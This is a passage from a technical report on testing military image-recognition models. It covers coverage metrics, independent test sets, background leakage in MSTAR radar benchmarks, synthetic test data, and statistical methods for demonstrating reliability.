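The 18 missing pairs may have something in common. If no flight includes camouflage netting, the tests miss all 12 pairs that involve it, three for each of the other four factors. The remaining 78 pairs still give 87% coverage. A programme could report more than 80% coverage without ever testing its detector on a netted vehicle, so a list of missing combinations is generally more useful than the percentage.

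Continuous variables such as altitude have no natural levels, so testers have to divide them into bands before they can count anything. If "middle" means 2,000 to 3,000 metres, a single flight at 2,100 metres counts as covering the whole band. The choice of bands also affects the coverage figure. Suppose the testers split every level in two, giving six levels per factor and 360 pairs. The same eight flights now cover at most 80 of them, or 22%. Neither the detector nor the tests have changed, so nobody should compare two coverage figures without the list of levels used for each.

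The coverage figure also does not fall when testers forget a factor. Dust on the lens might matter more than any of the five factors included, but coverage would still be 80%, because dust was never counted in the denominator. The autonomous-systems guidebook warns that coverage becomes harder to judge when a programme has not identified all relevant conditions early, or has described its variables at the wrong level of detail.

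Combinatorial coverage also gives every combination equal weight. Haze over farmland counts once, whether the detector will operate in it every morning or once a year, so testers need to weight conditions by frequency before they can estimate reliability. A combination counts as covered once it appears in the tests, even if the detector misses four times out of five under those conditions.

The measure still has some use despite these limits. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, observe that there are few good methods for judging the quality of a test set. To count coverage, testers must at least list what they mean by the domain, which lets others challenge the list.

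### Do coverage gaps predict errors?

Coverage would be worth more to a military buyer if gaps in it showed where a model will fail. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) proposed a way to look for this by comparing two data sets. Set-difference coverage is the share of combinations in one set that are missing from the other:

set-difference coverage of B relative to A = combinations in B but not in A / combinations in B

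Suppose the training data contain 60 pairs, images from the field contain 50, and the two sets have 45 in common. Then 5 of the 50 field pairs, or 10%, are new to the model. If developers had trained the model on the field images and used it on the original data, 15 of the 60 pairs, or 25%, would have been new. Unlike a count of shared pairs, this measure depends on which set the model was trained on.

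How well a model transfers between two data sets can depend on which one it was trained on. *Artificial Intelligence Certification in Operational Environments* (Cody, Adams and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment with aircraft in satellite images, in which a model trained on about 22,000 images from Southern California performed significantly worse on about 10,000 from Northern California. *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* describes what appears to be the same pair of sets, with 21,151 and 10,849 images. It also reports the reverse transfer, in which a model trained on the smaller set lost no accuracy on the larger one.

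The larger set had nearly twice as many images, so this result is surprising if more training data means a better model. The researchers explain it by set-difference coverage. Extra images help little when they repeat combinations already in the training data, and a smaller set can prepare a model better if it contains more of the combinations that will occur in use.

The explanation is plausible, but one pair of image sets can't establish it. The two sets come from different regions and may differ in ways that the chosen factors don't capture. The Northern California images might also be harder, and then a model trained on them would do well on easier images regardless of coverage. The explanation would be more convincing if researchers computed coverage first, used it to predict which models would fail, and then tested them.

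Broader evidence is mixed. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification* (2023) acknowledges that the usefulness of these measures depends on the data set. It proposes training a separate model to rearrange the data so that different classes lie further apart, then computing coverage on the result. Across six data sets, this widened the gap in set-difference coverage between correctly and incorrectly classified cases. However, the factors are no longer things like haze and altitude, which a commander could recognise in a domain statement.

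Developers can also use the gaps to decide what to collect next. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) compares unlabelled data with already labelled data and finds the combinations present only in the unlabelled data. Labelling the examples with those combinations first should add more variety than labelling a random batch. Chandrasekaran, Lanus and colleagues (2024) survey uses of coverage across the life of a machine-learning system and say it has "potential" to address the main limitations of testing. The evidence does not seem to support a stronger claim.

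### What the Department requires and what it advises

The Department of Defense's manual requires operational and live-fire test organisations to define the operational space, collect evidence, and develop a rationale for the system's performance across all of that space. This requirement appears in the part on running tests, which seems late because a team needs the list of conditions before it can plan any test. The planning rules partly make up for this. They require test plans to describe how training and validation data relate to the test data, for instance in their coverage of expected operational conditions, and to allow for features of the environment that could push the system outside its expected limits.

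Operational test agencies must also define criteria for when testing is adequate. The manual's two example metrics are how similar the test data are to the training data and whether the data set contains the feature interactions that occur in the operational environment. The second is very close to set-difference coverage. The manual also includes combinatorial testing among the methods tests should use, and defines it as systematic testing of all possible interactions of a system's input parameters.

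Defining criteria is therefore compulsory, but the metrics are only examples. The manual doesn't specify a minimum coverage, a standard list of factors, or whether testers should count pairs or triples. A single percentage for every system would make little sense, because the figure depends so much on the chosen levels. Still, a programme could satisfy the text with five coarse factors, and an outsider who saw only the coverage figure couldn't tell.

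The developmental test office published the autonomous-systems guidebook in September 2025 as advice, and the Department of Defense describes it there as "not a directive". The guidebook covers military systems that act physically and independently, such as unmanned ground vehicles, and excludes decision aids that don't act. It would therefore cover the vehicle detector as part of a drone that steers itself, but not when the detector marks photographs for an analyst.

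The guidebook mainly adds an estimate of how large the domain of use can be. It lists ten weather factors, including humidity, wind, sun angle and visibility. It also lists terrain, from vegetation to the hardness of the ground, background clutter such as pedestrians and wildlife, threats, and friendly forces. It estimates that these factors can combine in billions to trillions of ways. Twenty factors with three levels each would give about 3.5 billion combinations. In older systems, a human operator handled much of this variety by noticing the conditions and adjusting. An autonomous system has to make those adjustments itself, so testers have to check that it does.

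The guidebook distinguishes the quality of each test point, meaning its realism, from the number of points, and warns that repeating identical conditions shows how much results vary but not how the system performs across the domain. To increase the number of points, it suggests simulation, which can run an autonomy program through trillions of scenarios faster than real time. But simulated haze is only as realistic as the model used to generate it, so testers gain volume and lose some realism. The guidebook also suggests automated searches for outliers and for the boundary where performance breaks down. It doesn't claim that its methods guarantee success.

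### Why the boundary may not hold

Some systems may have no stable domain to cover. The Defense Innovation Board's principle depends on a well-defined domain, but the Board conceded in the supporting document that defining one "can be incredibly difficult" for certain machine-learning systems, including those that keep learning in use. It concluded that these systems need new research and new testing standards.

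The stated domain of use is supposed to be the range of conditions in which testers have tested the system. If a vehicle keeps learning after testing, a statement such as "desert, farmland and towns" can go out of date without anyone editing it. In an example from the autonomous-systems guidebook, a vehicle gets stuck on fallen branches and adapts by avoiding brown surfaces. This may help in woodland, but the vehicle might now refuse to cross a ploughed field that it handled well in testing. The guidebook therefore describes test results for systems that keep learning as a snapshot.

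A frozen model avoids this problem, but an enemy will still try to choose the conditions in which it is weakest. If a detector works on vehicles under standard netting, the enemy has a reason to try thicker netting, then decoys, then wet straw. The 18 untested pairs in the 80% example are a small part of the domain if conditions arise at random, but an enemy who discovers one of them can use it every day. A test plan that lists "netting" as a level also covers only the enemy behaviour that the testers imagined.

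The manual partly accounts for this by requiring live-fire testing to include attempts to evade the model with manipulated inputs and to probe it for information, both of which an enemy might use to find its limits. DoD Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, also requires such weapons to work against adversaries who adapt. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Department to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year, as Edwards (2026) reported in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*.

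### Narrower uses and out-of-domain detection

The simplest way to close a gap in coverage is to narrow the domain until the tests cover it. For example, the test set that covered 78 of 90 valid pairs fell short because it had no netting. If the programme removes netting from the domain, only those 78 pairs remain valid, and coverage rises from 87% to 100% without another flight. This is honest as long as users keep the detector away from netted vehicles. Users can see snow and avoid using the detector in it, but they often can't avoid netting, because the enemy decides what to cover and netting is meant to go unnoticed. Narrowing therefore works best for conditions that users can observe or control.

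Permitted uses also tend to widen under pressure. The autonomous-systems guidebook gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for static targets such as buildings, which crews later learned to use against moving vehicles. It treats such improvisation as normal and often valuable, and it counts failing to use a system where it would work as a problem, alongside using it where it won't. A commander who has nothing else available may override a narrow domain statement even when it is correct.

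The other approach is to have the system detect when it has left its domain. The Defense Innovation Board recommended this, especially for high-risk uses of less mature technology. The system could then request guidance from a human operator or stop what it was doing.

A drone already measures its altitude, position and the amount of light, so a short program can compare these with the limits in the domain statement. Recognising an unfamiliar scene in the image itself is harder. Engineers commonly use the model's internal numbers to score how far each new image lies from the training images, and the system raises an alert when the score exceeds a threshold. They can also use the model's confidence in its output, but models are sometimes highly confident about images unlike anything in their training data.

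Even a good detector of unfamiliar images may produce mostly false alerts when such images are rare, just as the vehicle detector's precision fell where vehicles were rare. If 1 image in 100 is out of domain, and the detector catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the others, about 15% of its alerts are correct. A crew that gets more than five false alerts for every real one may soon stop looking at the alerts.

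Such a detector also compares images with the training data rather than with the domain of use. It may usefully flag farmland that the domain permits but the developer never photographed. However, it would raise no alert if someone used the vehicle detector to follow civilian cars through a familiar town, because the images would look ordinary. It would also miss decoys realistic enough to resemble the training examples.

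People therefore remain part of the check. The manual requires operational testers to evaluate how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it leaves its expected performance envelope, and whether they recognise unexpected behaviour in time to react. For the vehicle detector, testers could include some snow scenes without warning the analysts and count how many notice that the detector has become unreliable.

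## Test data kept from the developer

A detector's test images should be kept from its developer. If the developer has seen them, or has adjusted the model until it did well on them, the score is a poor guide to how the model will do on new images. The Department of Defense distinguishes four data sets in its operational test manual.

| Data set | Who holds it | Purpose | Cases unlike the training data |
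| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training | Developer, with access for testers | Fitting the model's parameters | Does not apply |
| Validation | Developer, with access for testers | Checking how well the model learns and choosing its training settings | No, it comes from the same population |
| Test | Developer and testers | Assessing the finished model's capabilities and limits | Possible, but not required |
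| Independent test | Testers only | Evaluating performance in operations | Required, alongside familiar cases |

Developers use the validation images to choose settings such as the size of the network, often through k-fold cross-validation. With k = 5, the developer divides the data into five parts, trains on four, checks the result on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been used once for checking. The chosen settings may have scored best partly by luck, as may the best of several training runs, so the test set contains fresh images. Both sides hold the test set so that they evaluate the model consistently.

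The independent test set shares no instances with the other three sets, and developers do not receive it. It must represent real operations, draw on existing scenarios such as those for defence planning, and allow for erroneous inputs. For the vehicle detector, a familiar case might be a truck on a desert road, and a new case might be the same truck beside a wheat field.

The Department of Defense's developmental guidebook describes an easier way to get test data. Developers commonly set aside 10 to 30% of their data and may then divide this portion between themselves and outside testers. The guidebook advises checking that the portions are statistically similar. Suppose the developer has 40,000 desert images and sets aside 8,000, half of them for the government. Testing on the government's 4,000 images can show whether the model has merely memorised its training examples. But those images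 contain no wheat fields, and the developer who collected them has had the chance to look at them. An independent set as the manual defines it will usually need its own collection, which costs much more than a random split.

### The trusted agent

Somebody has to build and label the hidden test set and keep it from the developer. The Department of Defense requires the programme manager to work with the operational and live-fire test organisations to establish a "trusted agent" to help develop and maintain the test sets. The test organisations then work with the agent to identify data not used in training and withhold them for independent testing.

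The manual's procedures don't specify who may fill this role, but a government laboratory or a contractor with no stake in the programme could. Programme managers generally want their programmes to pass, so it matters that the test organisations help appoint the agent. The procedures are also slightly unclear about which data to withhold. They require testers to withhold "the test datasets", but elsewhere in the manual developers and testers share the test set. The agent is probably meant to guard the independent set.

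Developers will also ask the agent to release hidden test data. If a detector misses 30 trucks, its engineers will want to see those images and may be unable to fix the fault without them. Once they have the images, the agent can no longer count those cases as independent and has to replace them. A programme that expects to find faults should therefore plan for more hidden data than one test needs.

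### Near-duplicates and repeated tuning

A test score can be too high even if nobody cheats. Suppose a drone films trucks on a road and saves one frame per second, and the developer randomly picks 20% of the frames for testing. A test frame usually has one neighbour a second earlier and another a second later. The chance that at least one of them is in the training set is 1 − 0.2 × 0.2, or 96%. In that case, the model has already been trained on a correctly labelled image of the same truck from almost the same angle.

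The manual's ban on common instances would not catch this, because two frames taken a second apart are different instances. A cryptographic hash would not catch it either, because it finds only exact copies. Splitting the data by flight solves the problem by putting all the frames from one flight into the same set. Belloni, Aouf and colleagues used a radar data set split in a similar way, by imaging session, in *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*. Their group at Cranfield University had imaged scale models of three armoured vehicles over several sessions and put all the images from each session into either the training set or the test set. The laboratory background and the angle of the turrets also differed between the two sets.

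Repeated tuning can raise a score even when the developer never sees a test image. An extreme case shows how. A contractor with no detector at all submits coin flips for 2,000 hidden image tiles and learns only the score. Whenever a set of flips scores below 50%, the contractor swaps every "vehicle" for "no vehicle", which lifts it above 50%. After swapping, the average set scores about 50.9%. The contractor does this 400 times and then submits, for each tile, the answer that most of the 400 sets gave. The small advantages add up. For k sets of guesses and n tiles:

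expected score ≈ Φ(√(2k / πn)) = Φ(√(800 / 6,283)) ≈ Φ(0.36) ≈ 64%

Here Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given value. On new tiles, the same method would score 50%.

A developer who tries 400 settings and keeps whatever raises the score is using information that the scores leak about the test data, usually without meaning to. Testers can reduce this leak by scoring each model once, or by reporting only whether it passed. The manual's procedures set no limit on how often testers may score a developer's models against the independent set.

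### Vehicles recognised by their background

A test can also mislead even if its data are kept completely secret. If every tank in a collection stood in one field and every truck in another, a model could tell them apart by their backgrounds. The best-documented military case is MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a collection of 1990s radar images that the Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA released publicly. The images come from synthetic aperture radar, which builds a picture of the ground from echoes collected by a moving aircraft and works at night and in bad weather. For more than 25 years, MSTAR has been the main benchmark for software that identifies vehicles in such images.

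MSTAR's standard test covers ten vehicle types, including tanks, armoured carriers, a truck and a bulldozer. Models train on radar images taken at a downward angle of 17 degrees, and testers score them on images taken at 15 degrees. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (Dong, Han and colleagues, 2023) points out that the vehicles' serial numbers and configurations are the same in both sets. A model that passes has therefore recognised the same individual tank from a slightly different angle, and it may or may not recognise another tank of the same type.

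Modern networks score about 99% on this test. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, measured how accurate a network could be with the vehicle removed. The images are 128 pixels square with the vehicle in the middle. Shaya blanked out the central 96 by 96 pixels, leaving a frame of ground 16 pixels wide, then trained and tested a network on the frames alone. The network identified the right vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

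Shaya repeated the experiment on ATRNet-STAR, a newer collection of 40 civilian vehicle types in five kinds of scene. The figures below are percentages of correct answers, averaged over three training runs.

| Test | Whole image | Background only | Vehicle only | Guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSTAR, standard test | 99.1 | 73.3 | 98.5 | 10 |
| ATRNet-STAR, random split | 90.8 | 63.3 | 87.3 | 2.5 |
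| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8 | 6.9 | 30.8 | 2.5 |

For the last row, the network was trained on two simple scenes and tested on three cluttered ones. It did better with the background removed, so the ground had gone from improving its accuracy to reducing it. The whole-image network scored 96.8% on held-back images from the two training scenes but only 22.8% on the cluttered ones. A developer relying on validation data would have missed this drop, which an independent tester would have found.

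Near-duplicates probably also contributed to the figures for the random split, since, according to Shaya, images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are almost identical. Shaya's paper is a single-author preprint that uses mainly one type of network, but its result on MSTAR agrees with many earlier studies.

The background carries enough information to identify a vehicle, but a network trained on whole images may not use it. Belloni and colleagues came closer to testing this by training a network on whole MSTAR images, then blacking out parts of the test images only. Accuracy fell from 98% to 27% with the vehicle hidden, and to 33% with the background hidden. Results varied greatly by vehicle type. With the background hidden, the network recognised one anti-aircraft vehicle 99% of the time, but one armoured carrier only 6% of the time. It recognised that carrier 70% of the time from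 the background alone. Some of the fall in accuracy must come from the black patches themselves, which were absent from the training images. Shaya avoided most of this problem by using the same masks in training and testing.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, put a number on the background's share of the decision. They used the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players. Here the players are the vehicle (V), its radar shadow (S) and the background (B), and v is the network's score for the right answer when it can see only the listed regions. The background's share averages what it adds to every combination of the others:

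share of B = ⅓[v(B) − v(none)] + ⅙[v(B,V) − v(V)] + ⅙[v(B,S) − v(S)] + ⅓[v(B,V,S) − v(V,S)]

The background accounted for between 27% and 50% of the total across eight networks. The network with the highest test accuracy, 98.2%, also relied most on the background. Eight networks are too few to establish a general rule, but a buyer who chose by test accuracy alone would have picked the network most likely to fail in a different field.

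The background in MSTAR images can reveal the vehicle type, even though all the scenes are flat grassland. Differences in the vegetation's height, density and water content change the radar echo. Li and colleagues found that each vehicle type had its own typical ratio of vehicle brightness to background brightness, which was about the same in the training and test images. When they randomly varied the background's brightness to remove this clue, the networks relied less on the background, but the larger ones still used the texture of the ground.

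Belloni and colleagues note that radar waves can bounce between a vehicle and the ground beside it, so nearby pixels may contain real information about the vehicle's shape. This could explain part of the effect, but not all of it. In Shaya's experiment, accuracy fell only from 74.9% to 73.3% when the blank square grew from 64 to 96 pixels, so the useful information was not concentrated next to the vehicle.

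Researchers have known about the problem for two decades, but MSTAR remained the usual benchmark. Shaya credits Rolf Schumacher and colleagues with demonstrating the problem in 2004 and 2005 and warning against extrapolating MSTAR scores to real conditions. In the same years, a NATO group with specialists from more than ten NATO countries and organisations worked on evaluating such classifiers. *Ground Target Automatic Recognition by Radar* (Kempf, Vignaud and colleagues, 2008) reports on the group's work.

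Networks would still have scored about 99% on MSTAR if a trusted agent had kept the test images secret for 25 years. Secrecy prevents developers from tuning to the test images, but the leak through the background came from collecting the training and test images in the same places with the same vehicles. To stop it, testers need images from other places, and preferably of other individual vehicles. They can also ask for the background-only score, which takes one extra training run and can reveal differences between models that the usual score misses. For example, a network pre-trained on about 180,000 radar images matched Shaya's main network on MSTAR at 99.1%, but scored 79.2% from the background alone, almost 6 points more than Shaya's network.

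Shaya's other experiments suggest that an independent test set should include radar angles far from those used in training. With the amount of training data held fixed, networks trained at one radar angle scored 83 to 89% at that angle. Over all the combinations tested, mean accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away and 26% when it was 45 degrees away. MSTAR's standard test has a gap of only 2 degrees, so it is a very easy test of how well networks handle new angles.

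Lacking training images at an angle for only some vehicle types can do more harm than lacking them for all types. In one experiment, 30 vehicle types had training images at the test angle and 10 had none closer than 45 degrees to it. The network identified 69% correctly for the 30 types and 9% for the other 10, compared with 22% when no type had images at that angle. It mistook the 10 types for one of the other 30 in about 90% of cases. A single average would hide this, so testers need enough images withheld from the developer to report results for each vehicle type and angle.

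### A set that grows and a benchmark that stays fixed

An independent test set goes out of date as enemies, sensors and places of deployment change. The Department of Defense therefore says that model testing may include expanding the set over time to make it more comprehensive, and wants programmes to define that expansion in their requirements and test plans. Test plans must also identify how a system's performance is changing and how the changes relate to earlier tests. This is hard if the test set has changed, because scores are comparable only on a fixed benchmark.

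Suppose the hidden set has 2,000 images, on which last year's detector scored 90%. The agent adds 1,000 images of vehicles under a new kind of camouflage net. This year's detector gets 92% of the old images right and 70% of the new ones, for a combined score of 84.7%. That is lower than last year's 90%, but the two scores come from different sets of images. If testers run last year's detector on the new images and it gets 60%, its combined score is 80%, and the new detector is better on both the old and the new images.

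Testers can meet both demands with a fixed core set and dated extensions. The 2,000 core images never change, so scores on them can be compared across years. Testers score each extension separately and freeze it once it is complete. They also run the previous model on every new extension, as in the example, to tell whether a change in score comes from the model or from the difficulty of the test.

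This costs more than a single set because the programme must keep old models in working order, with the software and perhaps the hardware they need. Each extension is also small. With 1,000 images and a score of 70%, sampling error alone gives a 95% range of about 2.8 points either side, so a modest improvement on the new nets could go unnoticed. The core also gets older, and every score that reaches the developer reveals a little about it. At some point testers have to retire it and run the same models on the old and new cores to connect the two series. The manual doesn't prescribe this arrangement, and a programme that pooled its data and explained the change in its plan would probably comply.

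### Synthetic test data

Some conditions, such as a convoy under missile attack, are too rare or too dangerous to photograph in quantity. The Department of Defense requires test strategies to include simulation for "infrequent and dangerous conditions", and it allows synthetic data in the independent set. Test plans must state clearly which data are real and which are synthetic.

Testers can make synthetic data without a full simulation by altering a real image, blending several, or moving a vehicle to another background. The last method exposes the fault in MSTAR without another flight. Shaya reports that Geng and colleagues found accuracy fell to between 50 and 60% when they swapped the ground around the test vehicles. However, a visible seam around a swapped vehicle could cause errors in a model that would have worked on the real scene.

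Synthetic images that look realistic can still be poor test data, because models often respond to patterns that people don't notice. The Department of Defense suggests several checks in its guidebook. One uses principal components analysis, which finds the directions in which a data set varies most. If real and synthetic images vary in very different directions, the generator is probably flawed. Testers can also apply explanation tools, such as the saliency maps in JATIC, to both kinds of image and see whether the same features drive the model's output.

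The most direct way to check simulated test data is to run the model on matched pairs of real and simulated images. Suppose testers have 100 real images taken in haze and simulate the same 100 scenes. If the detector finds 80 of the real vehicles and 95 of the simulated ones, the simulated haze is too easy. The Air Force Research Laboratory has published a radar data set for such comparisons, SAMPLE, which contains measured images of ten vehicle types and a synthetic counterpart for each image.

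All of these checks need real images for comparison, but synthetic data are most useful where real images are scarce. The guidebook describes the same problem for simulation in general. Statistical methods can help when live tests cover a small part of what has been simulated, but they cannot validate a simulation for conditions where there are no live data, because the system's behaviour may change abruptly there. If synthetic images match real ones in ordinary haze, that gives some confidence in synthetic images of thick haze, but much less in those of smoke from burning fuel. When the Department published the guidebook in February 2025, it had issued no official guidance on how programmes should validate and accredit data for machine learning, synthetic or real.

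Synthetic images can also reintroduce the leak that the independent set is meant to prevent. If the developer and the trusted agent use the same simulator, both sets may contain its quirks, such as shadows that are always slightly too sharp, even if they have no images in common. A model that has learned to use those shadows will do well on the hidden set and worse outdoors. The agent should therefore use a different generator where one exists and report the score on synthetic images separately from the score on real ones.

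The guidebook quotes a Defense Science Board study that proposed simulating thousands of cases, then using live trials to check that the system behaves as it did in simulation in the unusual cases at the edges of its performance. For the vehicle detector, testers might simulate every combination of smoke, netting and low sun, pick the 20 with the worst results and the 20 with the most surprising successes, and stage as many of those 40 as the range safety officer allows.

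## From test counts to a reliability figure

Those 40 staged trials would show where the detector is weakest, but not how often it will fail in ordinary use, because the testers deliberately picked unusual cases. A commander deciding whether to depend on the detector wants a reliability figure, such as a 95% chance of getting through a patrol without a serious miss. Engineers have long produced such figures for hardware, and some of their methods also apply to trained models.

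### Demonstration tests for hardware

For equipment that crews repair and use again, such as a radio, engineers usually express reliability as the mean time between failures, which is the total running time divided by the number of failures. Ten radios that run for 500 hours each and fail 20 times between them have a mean time between failures of 5,000 / 20, or 250 hours. If failures occur at a constant average rate, the chance of completing a mission of t hours without one is

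reliability = e^(−t / mean time between failures)

For a 24-hour mission, this gives e^(−24/250), or about 91%.

A buyer can check a claimed reliability figure with a demonstration test. Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, describe the usual method, life testing, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Testers run several units under actual operating conditions and record when each one fails, without considering how the units work internally.

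The test can pass a bad design or reject a good one. Suppose the buyer requires an average of 250 hours between failures and accepts a radio only if the test units run for a total of 750 hours without a failure. A design that only just meets the requirement has an e^(−3), or 5%, chance of passing, so the buyer is well protected. But a design that averages 500 hours, twice the requirement, has only a 22% chance. A longer test that allows a few failures is fairer to the manufacturer but costs more.

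### Why accuracy is not reliability

Software doesn't wear out. Given the same input and the same internal state, an ordinary program is right every time or wrong every time. Butler and Finelli point out that failures still arrive at random, because the outside world supplies the inputs at random. If each input has the same probability p of causing an error, and the system receives K inputs an hour for t hours, then

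probability of no error = (1 − p)^(Kt)

Suppose the vehicle detector examines one frame per second during a six-hour patrol, or 21,600 frames. Even if it is 99.99% accurate per frame, its chance of completing the patrol without an error is 0.9999^21,600, or about 12%.

Such a detector might still be excellent, because most single-frame errors do no harm. If it misses a truck in one frame, it will usually detect the truck in the next. Testers therefore need to define failure as something that matters to the user, such as a missile launcher crossing the camera's view without being detected once. They then have to count launchers, and they can't work out from a test set of 2,000 separate tiles how many the detector would miss entirely.

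The formula also assumes that all frames are equally difficult and that errors are independent, and both assumptions fail when an aircraft flies from clear air into haze.

### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a trial is one complete patrol, which either succeeds or fails, and the system's true reliability is R. The chance that it succeeds in n independent trials in a row is R multiplied by itself n times, or Rⁿ. Testers who want confidence C that the reliability is at least R choose n large enough that a system no better than R would rarely pass:

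Rⁿ ≤ 1 − C

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

For R = 0.99 and C = 0.95, this is −2.996 / −0.01005, or 298.1, which rounds up to 299 trials.

| Reliability to demonstrate | Failure-free trials at 90% confidence | Failure-free trials at 95% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 22 | 29 |
| 0.95 | 45 | 59 |
| 0.99 | 230 | 299 |
| 0.999 | 2,302 | 2,995 |
| 0.9999 | 23,025 | 29,956 |

At 95% confidence, the number of trials required is roughly 3 divided by the permitted failure rate, so each tenfold improvement in reliability requires about ten times as many trials. Raising the confidence level takes far fewer additional trials.

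A single failure doesn't prove that the system is bad, but testers then need 473 trials in total to demonstrate a reliability of 0.99 at 95% confidence. They should decide before they start how many failures they will allow. If a contractor may modify the system after each failed test and start again, and the modifications don't affect its reliability, a system with a reliability of exactly 0.99 has about a 40% chance of passing within ten attempts.

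Good systems also often fail this test. A system with a true reliability of 0.995 has half the permitted failure rate, but only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. To be reasonably confident of passing, a contractor needs a system with perhaps a tenth of the permitted failure rate, and even that system has about a one in four chance of failing the test.

A trial counts only towards the reliability figure for the version tested. The Department of Defense notes in its guidebook that frequent configuration changes make it harder to generalise from particular tests. A contractor could easily release a new model before testers have flown 299 patrols with the old one.

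### Butler and Finelli's argument

Butler and Finelli considered software whose failure could kill people, such as flight controls. Designers of such systems traditionally aim for a failure probability between one in ten million and one in a billion for missions of one to ten hours. At one in a billion for a ten-hour mission, the mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait 114 years on average for the first failure, and one failure is far too few for a good estimate.

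Engineers had hoped to shorten the wait with reliability growth modelling, in which they correct each fault they find, measure the new failure rate, fit a curve to the improvement, and extrapolate. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability fell from 0.98 per input after the first correction to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

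Redundancy is less promising than it first looked, because programmers working separately tend to find the same parts of a problem difficult. In one such design, three teams each write a version of the program, and the system follows the majority. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, at least two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs, and far more of their failures coincided than would be expected if they were independent.

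Testers also cannot establish independence by watching for joint failures. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in 10 million hours, hundreds of times more often than independence predicts. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure.

Butler and Finelli allowed one exception. If a system receives an input only once a month, and testers can run one every tenth of a second, they can reach the one-in-a-billion target in about 16 days. Butler and Finelli thought this of little help for real-time systems, because a flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, and testers also have to check whether each answer is right. For an image model, a person usually has to label the picture to make that check.

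Testers can still measure the reliability of an ordinary vehicle detector. Butler and Finelli classed anything that fails more than once in 1,000 hours as having low reliability, and a detector that fails on one six-hour patrol in 20 is well inside that range. The argument matters for rare disasters, such as an autonomous weapon attacking its own side. If a commander will accept such an attack only once in a million missions, the zero-failure rule requires about 3 million missions without one.

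### Replies to the argument

The reliability specialists who replied mostly accept the arithmetic. Littlewood concluded in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability levels anyone can scientifically justify claiming are "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for its most demanding class of software, while recognising that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

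One reply is to make tests easier to run. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests that testing a complete system enough may be feasible if testers can automate the trials or trust a realistic simulation. A reliability figure from simulated patrols is only as reliable as the simulation.

Another is to combine the tests with what engineers already know. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, did this with Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor states a degree of belief before the tests and revises it afterwards. Assessors can seldom justify a complete set of prior beliefs about every possible failure rate, so the method asks for only a few. The main one is a confidence θ that the system has reached an engineering goal, a failure probability of at most ε. Zhao and colleagues then look for the least favourable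 beliefs consistent with that statement. When the tests produce no failures, the worst case puts all the remaining doubt just above the failure probability p that the buyer will tolerate. Each success then shifts the odds slightly:

odds after n successes = θ / (1 − θ) × [(1 − ε) / (1 − p)]ⁿ

Suppose the buyer will tolerate a failure probability of 0.001, and the developers aimed for 0.0001. 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1. An assessor who is 90% sure that the developers met their goal starts at 9 to 1 and needs about 830 successes. One who is 10% sure starts at 1 to 9 and needs about 5,700. Under the zero-failure rule, both need 2,995.

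Zhao and colleagues used the same calculation for self-driving cars. A classical test would need 275 million miles without a fatality to show, at 95% confidence, that the cars are as safe as human drivers. The requirement falls to 69 million miles with 90% prior confidence that the cars are a hundred times safer than people, and rises to 476 million with 10%. Classical 95% confidence means that an unacceptable system would have at most a 5% chance of passing the test, whereas Bayesian confidence is the assessor's probability that this system is acceptable.

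The method requires more driving once a failure occurs. In one of the paper's examples with a single fatality, it needs about 3.9 billion miles, compared with 243 million for the classical calculation. Under this method, no amount of failure-free driving can support a reliability claim better than the original goal.

Whether fewer trials are enough then depends on where the 90% prior confidence comes from. Zhao and colleagues suggest a simple safety subsystem, such as one that stops a car, which engineers can verify by conventional means because it contains no machine learning. That is reasonable for a vehicle that can safely stop, but it is much harder to see an equivalent for the vehicle detector, since no simple program can tell whether a trained model has overlooked a truck. If the prior confidence rests on the contractor's own assurances, it does not justify running fewer trials.

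### Weighting failures by use

An operational profile states how often each condition will occur in actual use. Suppose the detector fails on 1% of vehicles in clear air and 10% in haze. Its overall failure rate is the average of the two, weighted by the profile:

| Share of use in haze | Calculation | Overall failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% | 2.8% |
| 60% | 0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 10% | 6.4% |

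The same model fails more than twice as often in a hazier region. A reliability figure is therefore incomplete without a profile, and the zero-failure rule works only if the trials cover conditions in the same proportions as real use. For example, 299 patrols in clear air provide very little evidence of the model's reliability in a hazy valley.

Testers can count failures separately for each condition and weight the failure rates by how often each condition occurs in the region of use, so they don't have to fly the conditions in those proportions. Suppose they have 1,000 clear images with 10 failures and 200 hazy images with 20. Pooling them gives 30 / 1,200, or 2.5%. For a region with 60% haze, the weighted estimate is 6.4%, with a 95% interval of about ±2.5 percentage points. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the 200 hazy images. With about 980 hazy and 220 clear images instead,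 the interval would have been half as wide.

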